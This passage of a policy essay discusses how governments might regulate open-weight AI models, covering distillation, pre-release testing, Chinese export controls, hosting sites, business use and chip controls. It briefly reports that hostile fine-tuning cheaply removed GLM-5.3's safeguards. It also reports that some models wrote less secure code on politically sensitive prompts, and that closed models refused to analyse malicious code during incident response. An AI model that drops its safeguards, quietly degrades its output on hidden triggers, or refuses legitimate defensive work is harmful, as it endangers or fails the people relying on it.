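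American policy at the training stage focuses on distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration distinguishes ordinary distillation from large-scale, covert copying of American models. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA attributed industrial-scale distillation campaigns to six leading Chinese developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

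Sanctions might deter future distillation campaigns, but they cannot remove copied abilities from published weights. They could also hurt developers who copied nothing. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could, in practice, lead to restrictions on models that companies had developed independently.

### The moment of release

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This works for a closed model because the developer controls access to it. For an open-weight model, these measures can do little more than end official downloads, because people keep the copies they already have. Reviewing an open-weight model before release is therefore far more useful than reviewing it afterwards.

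In the United States, an order signed by President Trump in June 2026 lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. According to the legal site Mondaq, the order is voluntary and expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence to publish a model.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not make it public. It applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, two conditions it does not clearly define. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

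Leaving out open-weight models is the wrong way round for a safety measure, since they most need checking before release. One explanation is that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That explains why the framework omits Chinese models, but not why it omits American ones. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

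A staged release also gives governments a chance to test a model before its weights are public. The British and American testing institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. They could warn defenders what to expect, but they had no power to delay the release.

China has drafted controls of its own. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published by AsiaOne, explains how the draft treats different kinds of access:

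- Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas.
- Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
- The controls would not apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.
- New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

The rules exempt public technology, which nobody can recall. The simplified licence matters more for future models because it could give officials a say before a Chinese developer publishes restricted technology. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

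If Beijing applied such a licence strictly, it could slow the spread of dangerous abilities more effectively than any American rule, because the developers are in China. Lawful users abroad would lose their cheapest source of strong models and would have no say in the decision.

### Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban

David Sacks, who had already warned of regulatory capture, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences.

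A test can also effectively ban open weights without mentioning openness. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report. GLM-5.3 might pass a legally required test of models as their developers release them, but it would fail one done after hostile fine-tuning. So would any other open-weight model with the same abilities, until someone invents a safeguard that survives it. A closed model with the same abilities could pass because its developer keeps the weights, so companies could sell access to abilities that nobody could legally release as open weights.

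Amodei replies that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than lawmakers deciding beforehand. He supports entirely exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also points to research on modular training, which might make open-weight models safer. Fortune (2026) answers Sacks by noting that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

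The outcome depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei's post does not specify. Anthropic has separately proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Such a regulator could refuse permission. A milder law could require developers to test their models and publish the results, which would warn hospitals and software makers without blocking any release.

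State politicians are already arguing over what to require of AI developers. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports, and fines for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Repeated tests suit closed models because their developers can act on each result, whereas a bad result for an open-weight model that has already been released can only serve as a warning.

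If a government could refuse releases and its test included fine-tuning, the law would limit how capable open-weight models could be. Most of today's models would fall below that limit. But the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the closed frontier, so they would reach a fixed limit soon after the closed ones did, and more of the useful models would exceed it each year. Filtering the training data might keep a model below the limit in biology, but probably not in hacking. Strict testing could therefore stop the open release of the best general-purpose models, as critics argue, though it would leave most open models unaffected, as Amodei argues.

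A national law would also not apply to foreign releases. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement, which he thinks is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Ion Stoica, the Berkeley computer scientist, doubted in his interview with Hall that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because each would be giving up something similar. Otherwise, he warns, China may see an American proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry.

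Congress has not settled how to regulate AI safety. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory testing in July, and Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. In early November, a technology coalition was still asking the next Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

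### Hosting and download sites

A government could order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove a model, but copies would survive elsewhere. Uko (2026) explains in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright American ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights are easy to download.

Cutting off access to Chinese models would greatly disrupt lawful users. These models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site over the year before the House report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research". American scientists would then know less about models that the rest of the world kept using.

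Orders aimed at particular altered models make more sense. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed to criminalise possessing or distributing AI tools optimised for making child sexual abuse material. Police still have to find the copies, but the rule barely restricts honest people because hardly anyone has a lawful use for such a model.

Regulating companies that run open-weight models for customers is more promising than regulating download sites. These companies can refuse dangerous requests, though none of them stopped the Firefox experiment. A law could require them to check who their customers are and keep records of such requests. Stricter checks would push some attackers to hosts in other countries and turn away some security professionals with honest reasons to ask. The law firm Mishcon de Reya counts authorised security testing, regulated work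 and the analysis of sensitive data among the important lawful uses of open models.

### Businesses and public agencies

Businesses and public agencies are easier to regulate than anonymous downloaders, because they have contracts, auditors and something to lose. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

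*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including a national programme to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and other components inside a product. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and from federal contract work, though a narrow waiver process would allow exceptions to the federal ban.

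The labelling rules address a real gap, because a customer cannot follow a rule about Chinese models without knowing which products contain them. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Chinese model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it. A model is harder to trace once a company has fine-tuned and renamed it, so the accuracy of a bill of materials depends largely on suppliers' honesty.

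The Huawei comparison is less convincing, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

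Running a model locally does not protect a company from faults in the model. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a good reason to keep untested models out of power stations and government networks. The same concern applies to any model a buyer cannot properly examine, whatever country it comes from.

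Restrictions on users do very little to prevent crime. The chairmen describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for American businesses would not have prevented these attacks, and it could have left a victim with fewer ways to defend itself. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

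Governments can also influence the market as customers. Hedlin proposes that the United States promise in advance to pay developers for frontier open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, and he thinks it would have to offer tens of billions of dollars. Agencies that need customised models on their own machines could then prefer secure American ones. This would give developers a reason to build in safeguards before release, when they can still make a difference. Lawful users would have another model to choose from, although criminals could still download whichever model was least protected.

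### Chips

Chip controls are aimed at future models. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and China can make relatively few of them. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei called chip controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from taking the lead. They would also reduce the danger from future open-weight models by hampering training that American law cannot otherwise restrict.

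Export controls on chips do not stop attackers from using models that have already been released, because attackers can run them on rented chips. A chip shortage may even encourage Chinese companies to publish more model weights.

The controls also have gaps. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Developers can also rent chips in other countries without importing them. The administration has reportedly planned a rule to limit this, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Enforcing it would require cloud companies to find out who their customers are and what they are training, and honest customers would have to prove both.
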